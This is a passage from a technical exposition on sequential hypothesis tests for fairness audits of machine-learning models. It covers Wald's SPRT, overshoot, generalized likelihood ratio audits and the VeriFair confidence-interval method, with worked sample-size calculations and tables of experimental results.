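For sequences that end at the lower boundary, the factor is at most $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, so $\beta'\le\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}(1-\alpha')$. The same argument appears with integrals in lecture notes from LTCC, a London centre for graduate mathematics. The argument requires that the test end with probability 1, which Wald had also proved.

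Since $1-\beta'$ and $1-\alpha'$ are at most 1, two bounds follow:

$$\alpha'\le\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta},\qquad \beta'\le\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

In the example these bounds are 6.25% and 21.1%. Multiplying out the two original inequalities and adding them gives $\alpha'+\beta'\le\alpha+\beta$, so at most one error can exceed its target. But the bounds do not guarantee the 5% the auditor asked for. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) points out that people often use these boundaries anyway and the R package sprtt applies them.

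Raising the upper boundary slightly, from 16 to 20, guarantees an error probability of at most 5%. If the gap is $\varepsilon$, the likelihood ratio $e^{L_n}$ is an e-process, because each factor has the expected value $\int \frac{p_\eta}{p_\varepsilon}\,p_\varepsilon=\int p_\eta=1$. By Ville's inequality, it reaches $1/\alpha=20$ with probability at most 5%. The same argument applied to the inverse ratio moves the lower boundary from 0.21 to $\beta=0.2$. With both changes, the test needs about 40 more pairs on average when the gap is 0.02.

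Wald's boundaries would give the desired error rates if $L_n$ always landed exactly on a boundary. In practice, the last pair moves $L_n$ slightly past the boundary, and this excess is called the *overshoot*. The final evidence is therefore stronger than the boundary requires, which usually makes both errors rarer than planned. The false-certificate rate can exceed 5% only if the missed-certificate rate is below 20%, which could happen if nearly all the overshoot were at the lower boundary.

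For normal data, Siegmund's approximation gives an average overshoot of 0.583 standard deviations of a single step. One step of $L_n$ has a standard deviation of 0.1 here, so the overshoot is about 0.06 and the error rates are roughly 4.8% and 19%. Testing only after every 100 pairs makes each step larger, which raises the overshoot to about 0.58 and lowers the false-certificate rate to about 3%, but the test then needs more pairs.

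Fischer and Ramdas recover some of this waste by "boosting". They discard the part of the last step that lies beyond the boundary, then enlarge every step by as much as the e-process condition allows. In their simulations with normal data and only an upper boundary, boosting reduced the sample size by 3.4% to 11.8%. The reduction was smallest when each observation carried little information, as in the health-cost example. Moving Wald's boundaries inward by Siegmund's estimate of the overshoot gave a larger reduction, but that correction is only approximate.

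### Expected sample size

Wald's equation says that when a sum of independent, identically distributed steps stops at a stopping time $N$ with a finite mean, its expected value is the expected number of steps times the mean step. Applied to $L_N$, this gives

$$\mathbb E[N]=\frac{\mathbb E[L_N]}{\mathbb E[Z]}\approx\frac{p\,u-(1-p)\,v}{\mathbb E[Z]},$$

where $p$ is the probability of a certificate. The approximation ignores overshoot. At a gap of $\eta$, the mean step is $(\varepsilon-\eta)^2/(2\sigma^2)=0.005$, and at a gap of $\varepsilon$ it is −0.005. The average numbers of pairs are therefore

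$$\frac{0.8\times2.77-0.2\times1.56}{0.005}\approx380\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.05\times2.77-0.95\times1.56}{-0.005}\approx270.$$

For any other gap $\Delta$, the auditor first needs $p$. Let $h=(2\Delta-\varepsilon-\eta)/(\varepsilon-\eta)$. For normal differences $e^{hZ}$ then has mean 1, and so does $e^{hL_N}$. Setting $p\,e^{hu}+(1-p)\,e^{-hv}=1$ gives

$$p\approx\frac{1-e^{-hv}}{e^{hu}-e^{-hv}}.$$

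At the midpoint both the mean step and $h$ are zero, so these formulas break down. There, $p=v/(u+v)$ and $\mathbb E[N]\approx uv/\mathrm{Var}(Z)$.

| True gap | Chance of a certificate | Average number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 230 |
| 0.02 | 80% | 380 |
| 0.03 | 53% | 440 |
| 0.035 | 36% | 430 |
| 0.04 | 21% | 390 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 270 |
| 0.10 | below 0.001% | 70 |

A fixed-sample test with the same two error rates needs about 620 pairs regardless of the gap. The sequential test saves the most pairs on the violating model, whose gap of 0.10 is far from both design values. Overshoot adds fewer than 20 pairs to the average number needed at gaps of 0.02 and 0.05.

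Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that among all tests whose two error rates are no higher, the SPRT has the smallest expected sample size at each of the two design gaps. The theorem does not cover the gaps in between, where the SPRT can need more pairs on average than a fixed-sample test. With both error rates set at 0.1%, for example, the SPRT would need about 4,770 pairs on average at the midpoint, while a fixed-sample test would need 3,820.

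Some audits also run longer than the average. If we treat $L_n$ as a continuous random walk, about one in six audits of the compliant model is still running after 620 pairs, as is about one in four audits of a model at the midpoint. An auditor with a limited budget can set a maximum number of pairs and give no certificate if the audit reaches it. This can increase missed certificates but not false ones.

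### From two gaps to two ranges

The error rates so far apply to gaps of exactly 0.05 and 0.02, but a violating model can have any gap of 0.05 or more. With normal data, adding 0.02 to every difference in an audit of a model with a gap of 0.05 gives an equally likely audit of a model with a gap of 0.07. This makes every $Z_t$ smaller, so $L_n$ is lower after every pair. If the shifted path reaches the upper boundary first, the original path did too. False certificates are therefore no more common at 0.07 than at 0.05. The same reasoning shows that missed certificates are no more common at 0 than at 0.02.

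The general condition is a *monotone likelihood ratio*, which means that for any two gaps, the density under the larger gap divided by the density under the smaller one never falls as the observed difference rises. Larger gaps then make evidence for compliance less likely at every step. Normal distributions with a known spread satisfy the condition, as do many other standard families with one unknown parameter. Fischer and Ramdas prove that, under this condition, their boosted test controls both error rates over the two ranges.

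The indifference zone lies between the two ranges and here covers gaps from 0.02 to 0.05. The test still reaches a verdict in this zone, usually within a few hundred pairs, but no error rate applies. Every model in the zone complies with the tolerance, so a certificate would be correct, yet a model with a gap of 0.04 gets one only 21% of the time. Developers of compliant models may therefore be denied a certificate, but the zone does not weaken the protection against false certificates.

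Choosing $\eta$ closer to the tolerance narrows the zone but lengthens the audit, because the sample size grows with the inverse square of $\varepsilon-\eta$. With $\eta=0.04$, the zone is a third as wide and a model with a gap of 0.04 passes 80% of the time, but the audit takes about 3,430 pairs on average.

### Gaps in either direction

If a gap of −0.05 is as bad as one of 0.05, the auditor runs two tests on the same pairs. The first compares 0.05 with 0.02, and the second −0.05 with −0.02. The auditor certifies the model once both tests have reached their upper boundaries, and ends the audit without certifying it as soon as either test reaches its lower boundary.

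As with the two Hoeffding bounds, each test can use the full $\alpha$. Using two tests causes few additional missed certificates. When the gap is 0.02, it is far from the second test's limit, so that test fails only about 0.3% of the time and usually finishes first, after about 150 pairs on average. At a gap of zero, each test fails about 3% of the time, so together they miss at most 6% of certificates.

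*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) presents an audit for classifiers that gathers likelihood evidence directly about the absolute gap between two groups' rates. The audit treats both rates as unknown.

### Must the two hypotheses be separated?

Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, considered Wald's test for checking fairness but rejected it. Their tool, VeriFair, instead samples until a confidence interval is enough to decide whether the model is fair.

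They first object that the SPRT can distinguish only hypotheses that are separated from each other, whereas an auditor wants to know which side of a single tolerance the model is on. The formula for $Z_t$ confirms this, since if $\eta=\varepsilon$, every step is zero and $L_n$ never changes.

The objection to this separation is weaker for certification, however, because the limit on false certificates covers every gap at or above the tolerance, and the whole indifference zone lies on the compliant side. No method can decide from few samples when the gap is close to the tolerance. VeriFair needs no indifference zone, but it may never stop if the gap exactly equals the tolerance, whereas the SPRT then stops after about 270 pairs on average.

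The auditor can also avoid choosing $\eta$ by replacing it at each step with an estimate of the gap from the earlier pairs, capped at $\varepsilon$. Because the estimate excludes the current pair, each factor in the likelihood ratio still has mean 1 when the gap equals $\varepsilon$, and certifying when the ratio reaches 20 keeps the probability of a false certificate to at most 5%. Robbins and Siegmund showed in the 1970s that this works for a one-sided null under a monotone likelihood ratio. The test has no lower boundary, so it usually keeps sampling a violating model until the budget runs out. In simulations by Fischer and Ramdas, it also needed more data than a test that was given the alternative in advance.

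### Must the distribution be known?

The second objection of Bastani and colleagues is more serious for regression. Wald's test requires knowing the form of the data's distribution, though not its parameters. This is no obstacle for a classifier's yes-or-no outputs in one group, since a single rate describes them completely. But the gap between two groups does not fully determine the distribution even for a classifier, because rates of 10% and 5% give the same gap as rates of 50% and 45%, with different variances. Pairing reduces two groups of regression outputs to one stream of differences, but does not determine the shape of their distribution.

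The standard deviation matters most. If the auditor assumes 0.3 and the true value is 0.36, the steps are more variable than the boundaries allow for, and the false-certificate rate at a gap of 0.05 rises from 5% to about 10%. If the true value is 0.45, the rate is about 17%. Assuming too large a value does not raise the false-certificate rate, but the test then uses more data than it needs.

The shape of the distribution matters less if the standard deviation is right. Because predictions lie between 0 and 1, each step of $L_n$ is at most about 0.35 in either direction, and the sum of hundreds of small steps is close to normal. For example, suppose 5% of the differences equal −1 and the rest equal 0.105. This lopsided distribution has a gap of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.24. If the formula uses that standard deviation, the false-certificate rate is still no more than about 7%.

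If the differences are normally distributed, the auditor does not need to know their standard deviation. The sequential t-test works with $Y_t=\varepsilon-D_t$ and divides every value by $|Y_1|$, which removes the unit of measurement. The likelihood of the rescaled values depends only on the ratio of the mean of $Y_t$ to its standard deviation. In the example, this ratio is 0 when the gap equals the tolerance and 0.1 when the gap is 0.02.

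*Supermartingales for One-Sided Tests* (Grünwald and Koolen, 2025) settled an open question by proving that the guarantee extends from a ratio of exactly 0 to all negative ratios, and so to every violating gap. This was difficult to prove because the evidence from the next observation, given the earlier ones, does not always rise with that observation. It does rise with the updated t-statistic, which contains all the information about the ratio in the rescaled data. The auditor's decision to stop may depend only on the rescaled values.

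But the t-test replaces one assumption with another. In the earlier example, the model's two predictions agree in 95% of pairs and differ by 1 in the rest, with a gap of exactly 0.05. About 20% of audits of this model begin with some 31 agreements in a row, which is enough to raise the t-test's likelihood ratio to 20 and falsely certify the model. The version with a fixed standard deviation of 0.3 would need 238 agreements in a row, because each one adds only 0.012 to $L_n$.

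A simple change removes the need to know the distribution: run the same test with $\sigma=1$. For any differences between −1 and 1 with mean $\Delta$, Hoeffding's lemma gives

$$\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda(\Delta-D_t)}\big]\le e^{\lambda^2/2}\quad\text{for every }\lambda,$$

and a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 gives exactly the right-hand side. The likelihood ratio computed with $\sigma=1$ is therefore an e-process for every violating model, whatever the shape of its differences. Certifying at 20 again limits false certificates to 5%. At a gap of 0.02 the mean step is only 0.00045, so a certificate takes about $\log 20/0.00045\approx6{,}660$ pairs on average. That is about 16 times as many as the test needs with the correct normal distribution and the same guarantee.

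Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, also reject the SPRT because it requires known distributions, and they rely on bounded losses instead. They add that a regression loss is bounded only if the outcomes are, which is a reasonable assumption for rainfall but perhaps not for financial losses. The gap in mean prediction avoids this problem because the developer can limit the predictions. For the gap in mean error, a few patients will cost more than $50,000, the amount scaled to 1. Counting their costs as $50,000 makes the test valid again, but the certificate then covers only the gap calculated with capped costs.

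## The 2026 likelihood-ratio audit with limited access to model outputs

Wald's test compares two exact gaps, and for yes-or-no decisions it also needs the group rates that produce each gap. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (June 2026) try to avoid specifying either the exact gaps or the rates. An outside auditor can send cases to a company's classifier but sees only its outputs. The null hypothesis is that the classifier complies, meaning the absolute gap between two groups is at most 0.05. The alternative is any larger gap.

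### Estimating the unknown rates from the data

Let $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ be the rates at which the model gives a positive decision in the two groups. After $t$ people, the auditor can compute the likelihood $L_t(\theta_a,\theta_b)$ of the decisions so far under any pair of rates. The auditor finds the best-fitting pair that violates the tolerance and the best-fitting pair that respects it, and compares the two:

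$$\Lambda_t=\log\frac{\sup_{|\theta_a-\theta_b|>\varepsilon}L_t(\theta_a,\theta_b)}{\sup_{|\theta_a-\theta_b|\le\varepsilon}L_t(\theta_a,\theta_b)}.$$

This is the *generalized likelihood ratio*. One of the two maxima always lies at the observed rates. The other lies where the rates differ by exactly $\varepsilon$, and a one-dimensional search finds it. $\Lambda_t$ is positive when the observed gap exceeds the tolerance and negative when it is smaller.

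The audit rejects compliance if $\Lambda_t\ge2.77$ and accepts it if $\Lambda_t\le-1.56$. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before the auditor runs out of people, the result is inconclusive.

The test uses Wald's boundaries with $\alpha=5\%$ and $\beta=20\%$, but the verdicts at the two boundaries are reversed because the null is now compliance. The nominal error rates are therefore 5% for false alarms and 20% for false certificates. An auditor who mainly wants to avoid false certificates should swap the two rates.

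In the health-cost example, with normal differences, a known standard deviation and an average difference of $\bar D_n$ after $n$ pairs, the statistic is

$$\Lambda_n=\pm\frac{n(\bar D_n-0.05)^2}{2\times0.3^2},$$

with a plus sign if the average is above 0.05 and a minus sign if it is below. (This counts only gaps in the positive direction.) An average of 0.10 leads to rejection after 200 pairs, and an average of 0.02 leads to acceptance after 312.

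### Scores, logits and the link to regression

Some classifiers also return a score between 0 and 1, or the *logit*, the unbounded number that the model converts into the score. For these outputs, Pitsiorlas and colleagues replace the yes-or-no likelihood with a normal likelihood in which each group has its own mean and both groups have the same variance. The test then compares the gap between the means with a tolerance.

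An auditor of a regression model could use this part. If the scores are the model's predictions, the gap between their means is $|\Delta|$, the absolute value of the gap in mean prediction. For a classifier, the mean score is only a proxy for the decisions. Suppose a classifier approves everyone who scores above 0.5. If all men score 0.51 and all women 0.49, the score gap is 0.02, but the gap in approval rates is 1. If all men score 0.95 and all women 0.55, the score gap is 0.40, but the gap in approval rates is zero because everyone is approved.

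The tolerance of 0.05 doesn't apply to scores or logits either. Pitsiorlas and colleagues use separate "operational" tolerances for them but do not give the values.

The normal version also has a practical problem. It re-estimates the shared variance at every step, separately for each hypothesis. With one person from each group, the best fit passes exactly through both values, so its estimated variance is zero, its likelihood is infinite, and the test as written would stop. An implementation needs a minimum sample size or a lower limit on the variance, and the paper specifies neither.

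### What the experiments found

The experiments used two data sets, the 2018 American Community Survey (ACS) for California and the older Adult census data. The models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the groups were men and women. One model was a neural network with two hidden layers, trained for 30 passes through the data, and the other was a smaller network trained for a single pass.

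The audits covered two kinds of gap. *Statistical parity* compares the shares of men and women with a positive prediction. *Equal opportunity* compares those shares only among people who actually earn more than $50,000. Each audit ran 20 times on the same people, in a new random order each time.

| Audit | True decision gap | Mean queries: decisions | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, ACS, larger network | 0.092 | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
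| Parity, ACS, smaller network | 0.089 | 2,412 | 2,406 | 691 |
| Parity, Adult, larger network | 0.172 | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| Parity, Adult, smaller network | 0.171 | 215 | 114 | 75 |
| Opportunity, ACS, larger network | 0.020 | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329 |
| Opportunity, ACS, smaller network | 0.009 | 1,257 | 550 | 2,829 |
| Opportunity, Adult, larger network | 0.075 | 2,751 | 2,757 | 2,512 |
| Opportunity, Adult, smaller network | 0.082 | 2,492 | 3,045 | 2,717 |

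For statistical parity, logits cut the number of queries by 60% to 71%. Scores helped on the Adult data but hardly at all on ACS. For equal opportunity, scores cut the queries on ACS by more than half, while most of the logit audits there ended without a verdict. On Adult, no type of access made much difference.

Richer outputs should help to some extent, because turning a number into a yes or no throws information away. *Checking assumptions*, a paper on the analysis of sex and gender in health research, gives an example in which splitting a variable at its median loses as much power as discarding 36% of the data. A loss of that size would not explain a 70% saving on ACS. Much of the rest probably comes from the change of target, since the logit audit tests a different gap against a different tolerance. An auditor of a regression model shouldn't expect a similar saving from the same switch.

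The paper compares the decision-only audits with a fixed-sample baseline, which uses the whole budget and then gives a verdict.

| Audit (decisions only) | Correct | Wrong | Inconclusive | Fixed-sample accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, ACS, larger network | 75% | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Parity, ACS, smaller network | 70% | 0% | 30% | 95% |
| Parity, Adult, both networks | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
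| Opportunity, ACS, larger network | 70% | 0% | 30% | 95% |
| Opportunity, ACS, smaller network | 90% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Opportunity, Adult, larger network | 20% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Opportunity, Adult, smaller network | 30% | 0% | 70% | 100% |

When the gap is 0.17, the sequential audit makes no errors and uses about 200 queries instead of 4,000. When the gap is 0.075 or 0.082, most runs are inconclusive. The accuracy comparison is somewhat unfair to the sequential audit, because an inconclusive run counts as a mistake, while the baseline always gives a verdict.

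The table also contains little evidence about certification, because only two of the eight audits involve a compliant model. The researchers trained further models with a fairness constraint, including one with a parity gap of 0.029 on ACS, but they report only these models' gaps and no audits.

### Why Wald's proof does not apply

Pitsiorlas and colleagues call their boundaries "operational decision rules" and claim no exact error rates. They are right not to claim them, because Wald's proof depends on comparing two fixed distributions, and the probabilities of all possible sequences must add up to 1 under each.

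With a generalized likelihood ratio, the auditor picks the best-fitting alternative after seeing the data, so the choice depends on the sequence. These maximized likelihoods don't belong to any single distribution, and their sum can be far above 1. For two tosses of a coin with unknown bias, two heads have a likelihood of 1 under the bias that fits them best, and so do two tails. Each of the two mixed sequences has a maximized likelihood of 1/4, so the total is 2.5. For 100 tosses the total is about 13. If the coin is fair, this total is also the expected value of the ratio of the maximized likelihood to the fair coin's likelihood. An e-process has an expected value of at most 1, so this ratio is not an e-process and Ville's inequality does not apply to it.

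Maximizing the denominator is safe because it can only make the ratio smaller. But the two likelihoods switch places in the ratio when the auditor looks for evidence of compliance, so the proof also fails for certificates.

The false-alarm rate can exceed the nominal 5% after only five people. Suppose a model approves half of all men and half of all women, and the first five people are three men and two women. If the model approves all the men and refuses both women, or the reverse, $\Lambda_5=3.12$ and the audit ends with a finding of violation. The chance of one or the other is $2/32$, or 6.25%. Acceptance takes much longer, requiring 1,246 people even if the observed rates are exactly 50% in both groups.

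A constant boundary also fails in the long run, because the two hypotheses meet at 0.05. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2020), in *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test*, point out that in this case the boundary must grow with the sample size, at least as fast as $\log\log n$. By the law of the iterated logarithm, an audit of a model exactly at the tolerance always ends in a verdict if the boundary is constant and the budget is unlimited.

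A budget of 4,000 limits the excess error but does not restore the nominal error rates of 5% and 20%. For a health-cost model with a gap of exactly 0.05, checked after every pair with the normal statistic above, a rough calculation gives about 15% of audits ending in rejection, 40% in acceptance and 45% without a verdict.

The experiments have too few runs to establish the true error rates. The smaller network's 10% rate of wrong rejections on ACS comes from 2 runs out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 32%. If the true rate were 5%, two or more errors would occur in 26% of such experiments. It is a little worrying that both errors occurred at a gap of 0.009, which is well inside the tolerance, because a test should make fewer false alarms there than at a gap of 0.05. Early flukes like the one with five people are a plausible cause.

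None of the 120 decision-only runs on violating models ended in acceptance. This is encouraging, but the smallest gap among those models was 0.075, so the runs provide little evidence about models just above the tolerance.

### When the auditor runs out of people

The auditor in these experiments samples people without replacement from a fixed pool of held-out records. Pitsiorlas and colleagues define compliance by the gap in that pool. The likelihood, however, treats each decision as an independent draw from an infinite population.

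*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) explains how such sampling differs from independent sampling. The pool's values are fixed, and chance enters only through the order in which the auditor sees them, so no uncertainty remains once the auditor has seen everyone. The gain in precision is negligible while the sample is no larger than about the square root of the pool's size, and substantial when the sample is a sizeable fraction of the pool. When the auditor has seen half the pool, the standard error is about 30% smaller than under independent sampling. A likelihood that ignores this understates the evidence late in an audit, but that does not protect against early false alarms.

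In the equal-opportunity audits on Adult, the pool held only 3,362 people, fewer than the budget allowed, so every inconclusive run went through the entire pool. By then the auditor knew that the larger network's gap was 0.075, which is above 0.05, but still reported no verdict. The fixed-sample baseline also used all 3,362 records, so its 100% accuracy was guaranteed.

The correct rejections in these audits are less impressive than they look, because the runs that rejected must have crossed the boundary on a temporary fluctuation. Every ordering of the pool ends with the same counts and therefore the same $\Lambda$, and the inconclusive runs show that this final value is below 2.77. If the rejecting runs had continued to the end of the pool, $\Lambda$ would have fallen back below the boundary. The averages imply that the four rejecting runs for the larger network stopped after about 310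 people, and the six for the smaller network after about 460.

"Inconclusive" was the wrong answer if the audit concerns only the people in the pool, because the auditor should then report the gap after reading everyone. If the pool is a random sample of the people the model will serve, reading it in random order is the same as drawing independently from that population. The ordinary likelihood is then the right one, and even a full pool can leave real doubt about a gap of 0.075. An audit of a regression model in use usually concerns this wider population.

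For the first question, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas give confidence sequences for yes-or-no values and for bounded numbers such as predictions. *Tighter Confidence Intervals under Without Replacement Sampling via Empirical Rate Functions* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2026) derives intervals for a sample size fixed in advance.

### Boundaries that would carry a guarantee

Drug-safety monitoring has used a maximized likelihood ratio with calibrated boundaries for years. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes one such method, MaxSPRT, in which the analyst computes the critical value before monitoring starts from the error rate, the number of looks and the expected sample size at each look. The same approach would work here because the budget is fixed. For the health-cost example with normal differences, raising the boundary from 2.77 to a little over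 4 would keep false alarms to about 5% over 4,000 looks. For a classifier, the auditor would have to check many pairs of group rates, because the test's error rate depends on the group rates themselves as well as the gap between them.

An indifference zone removes the need for a budget. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, note that such zones are common because the right verdict often matters little when the hypotheses are very close. Suppose the null is a gap of at most 0.05 and the alternative is a gap above 0.08. The bound of Shin and colleagues then shows that a constant boundary of about 8.0 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, however long the audit runs. An older bound by Lorden gives a boundary of 10.7. If the gap is 0.10, the test with the 8.0 boundary needs at most about 720 pairs on average.

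Another repair changes the numerator and keeps boundaries close to Wald's. Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, modify the likelihood ratio so that it is valid for a null containing many distributions, and their test can run sequentially. Let $\hat\theta_{i-1}$ be an estimate of the two rates from the first $i-1$ people, $\theta^*$ the true rates, and $\Theta_0$ the set of compliant rates. If the model complies, then

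$$\frac{\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_{\hat\theta_{i-1}}(Y_i)}{\sup_{\theta\in\Theta_0}\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_\theta(Y_i)}\;\le\;\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_{\hat\theta_{i-1}}(Y_i)}{p_{\theta^*}(Y_i)},$$

where $Y_i$ is the decision about person $i$. The right-hand side is an e-process because each estimate uses only earlier people. The auditor can therefore reject compliance when the left-hand side reaches 20, which is 3.0 on the log scale. For a certificate, the maximum in the denominator runs over the violating rates instead. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) shows that a more powerful e-value always exists, though it can be much harder to compute.

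For yes-or-no decisions, this repair needs no further assumption about the distribution, but for predictions the auditor must still assume the correct distribution, such as the normal. The method of Shin and colleagues also works for any differences between −1 and 1 if the auditor sets the standard deviation to 1, as Hoeffding's lemma allows. The boundary then rises slightly, to about 8.3, but the limit on the average sample size at a gap of 0.10 rises from 720 pairs to about 8,300.

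## VeriFair: sampling until a confidence interval clears the tolerance

VeriFair keeps sampling until a confidence interval for the disparity lies entirely on one side of the tolerance. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama built it as an alternative to Wald's test. They designed it for classifiers, but nearly all of it also applies to regression.

### How the algorithm reaches a verdict

The user supplies a model, a tolerance, a permitted error probability $\alpha$ and a *population model*, which is a program that generates random people from each group. VeriFair uses only the model's outputs, so the model's internal workings don't matter. For a gap in mean prediction and a tolerance of 0.05, each round has four steps:

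1. Draw one person from each group, run the model on both, and update the two group averages.
2. Compute a radius for each average, which gives an interval for each group's true mean.
3. Combine the two intervals into an interval for the gap.
4. Return "true" if the upper end is at most 0.05 and "false" if the lower end is above 0.05. Otherwise, start another round.

For the third step, Bastani and colleagues give a set of inference rules. Each quantity has an estimate, a radius around it and a failure probability, which is the chance that the true value lies outside the radius. The rules compute these three numbers for any combination of quantities. For a difference, they subtract the estimates and add the radii and the failure probabilities. If two means each have a radius of 0.015 and a failure probability of 2.5%, their difference has a radius of 0.03 and a failure probability of 5%.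 Other rules cover products, reciprocals and the logical operators "and", "or" and "not".

The rules can also handle a relative tolerance, such as 5% of the average premium in Colorado's draft. The auditor tests whether $\mu_1-\mu_0-0.05\,\mu\le 0$, where $\mu$ is the average premium for all policies, and treats all three means as unknown. The auditor does not need a fixed $\varepsilon$ but must know an upper limit on premiums.

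Writing a ratio condition such as the four-fifths rule as a difference, $\mu_1-0.8\,\mu_0\ge0$, reduces the number of samples needed. With observed rates of 45% and 50%, the test can then decide once the confidence interval for each rate has a radius of 0.028. Using the rules for reciprocals and products instead requires a radius of 0.025, which takes nearly a quarter more data.

### A radius that holds at every sample size

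Hoeffding's inequality gives a radius for a sample size fixed in advance, but VeriFair stops as soon as the interval clears the tolerance. *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) simulated 1,000 random walks with no drift, and about 25% of them crossed the 5% Hoeffding limit within 100,000 steps.

VeriFair uses their *adaptive concentration inequality*, whose limit grows slightly faster than $\sqrt n$, as the law of the iterated logarithm requires. For the average of $n$ values between 0 and 1, the radius is

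$$r(\delta,n)=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\,\ln(\log_{1.1}n+1)+\tfrac59\ln(24/\delta)}{n}} .$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the sample average stays within this radius of the true mean at every sample size. None of the 1,000 simulated walks crossed the corresponding limit.

The first term in the numerator corrects for the repeated looks. If we group the sample sizes into blocks, each ending at a size 10% larger than the last, sample size $n$ falls roughly in block $k=\log_{1.1}n+1$. The first term reduces that block's share of the error probability by a factor of $k^{1.09}$. These shares have a finite sum, so the total error probability stays below $\delta$ even over infinitely many blocks.

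With $\delta=2.5\%$, the radius falls to 0.015 after about 29,500 samples. If the auditor fixes the sample size in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives that radius after 9,700 samples, so being able to stop at any time triples the number of samples needed. A cruder method, which applies Hoeffding's inequality at every sample size with an error allowance that shrinks as $1/n^2$, would take about 60,000 samples.

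### One error bound, and a test that may never end

The failure probabilities of VeriFair's intervals add up to $\alpha$, so the probability of a wrong verdict, whether a false certificate or a false alarm, is at most $\alpha$. A single confidence sequence for the gap gives the same guarantee. An auditor who wants different rates for the two errors can use separate upper and lower bounds on the gap.

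VeriFair stops with probability 1 if the true gap lies a distance $d>0$ from the tolerance. The radius shrinks to zero as the sample grows, and by the ordinary Hoeffding inequality, the estimated gap is very likely to be within $d/3$ of the true one in a large enough sample. Once the radius is also below $d/3$, the interval can no longer contain the tolerance. Bastani and colleagues use the ordinary inequality because their main theorem assumes that the test ends, so using that theorem to prove termination would be circular.

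If the gap equals the tolerance, $d$ is zero and the proof fails. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the interval contains the true gap, and therefore the tolerance, at every sample size, so the audit never ends. With $\alpha=5\%$, this would happen in at least 95% of audits of such a model.

Other methods can't avoid this difficulty. Zhao and colleagues cite a lower bound by Karp and Kleinberg, under which any test for the sign of an unknown mean needs on the order of $\ln\ln(1/d)/d^2$ samples. An auditor who runs out of budget before reaching a verdict can still publish the latest interval, because it is valid at any stopping time.

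### The experiments of 2019

Bastani and colleagues first compared VeriFair with FairSquare, a leading fairness verifier at the time. FairSquare bounds the group rates by numerical integration, so its results have no sampling error, but it has to analyse the classifier's code. They used FairSquare's own 39 problems, which involved decision trees, support vector machines and neural networks with at most two hidden units. Both tools had to determine whether one group's rate of positive decisions was at least 85% of the other's.

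With an error probability of $10^{-10}$, VeriFair solved all 39 problems in under 200 seconds each and was faster than FairSquare on 30. FairSquare exceeded its limit of 900 seconds on four problems, but it was faster on eight of the 13 problems with the simplest population model. The two tools agreed wherever both finished. VeriFair used about 5,000 to 520,000 samples per problem, which was practical because a program generated them.

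The larger experiment tested a neural network that recognises sketches of dogs. A second network generated the sketches, imitating drawings by people from the United States or other countries. The two networks had about 16 million parameters in total. The test required the recognition rate for foreign sketches to be at least 85% of the rate for American ones. With an error probability of $10^{-10}$, VeriFair finished in 697 seconds according to the paper's introduction, or 606 seconds and 28,000 samples according to its experiments section.

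The verdict was "unfair", since the true ratio was about 0.59. This result shows how quickly VeriFair can find a large violation, not how quickly it can certify a model. When Bastani and colleagues lowered the required ratio to 0.60, VeriFair needed 84 hours, even with a more lenient error probability of $10^{-5}$. At 0.59, it had not reached a verdict after 96 hours.

Computers have become faster since 2019, but the required sample sizes have not changed. Real people are also much harder to sample than a program's output. A certificate based on generated people covers only the population model, which may differ from the people the regression model will serve. If no population model is available, Bastani and colleagues suggest running VeriFair on real people as they arrive.

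### From yes-or-no decisions to predictions

The main theorem is stated for yes-or-no outputs, but its proof covers any output between 0 and 1. All it needs to know about the outputs is the bound from Hoeffding's lemma, which for an output $Z$ with mean $\mu$ is

$$\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda(Z-\mu)}\big]\le e^{\lambda^2/8}\quad\text{for every }\lambda.$$

Zhao and colleagues prove their inequality for every distribution that satisfies this bound. The termination proof also carries over, because the ordinary Hoeffding inequality applies to the same outputs. Bastani and colleagues propose the condition $|\mu_1-\mu_0|\le c$ for regression. If the audit measures the gap in mean signed error instead, the errors range from −1 to 1, so the radius doubles and the audit needs roughly four times as much data.

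In the health-cost example, with a total error of 5% and a limit in one direction, each group's interval gets a failure probability of 2.5%. If the sample gap is 0.02, VeriFair certifies the model once

$$2\,r(0.025,n)\le0.05-0.02=0.03,$$

which takes about 29,500 people per group. For the violating model, with a gap of 0.10, the distance to the tolerance is 0.05 and the audit takes about 10,500 per group. The stopping time varies less than in Wald's test, because the sample gap is already precise by then. Most audits of the compliant model end within about a quarter of the 29,500.

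The required sample size grows slowly as the error probability falls, but rapidly as the gap approaches the tolerance. For a gap of 0.02, lowering the error probability from 5% to $10^{-10}$ raises the requirement from 29,500 to 79,000 samples per group. At an error probability of 5%, a gap of 0.04 requires 270,000 samples per group, and a gap of 0.049 requires about 28 million.

Checking a limit on the disparity in both directions takes 31,200 people per group under VeriFair's rules. The rules count each mean twice, once for each direction, which halves the failure probability allowed for each interval. This halving is unnecessary because the same two intervals can be used to check both directions.

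### Narrower intervals from pairing and tuning

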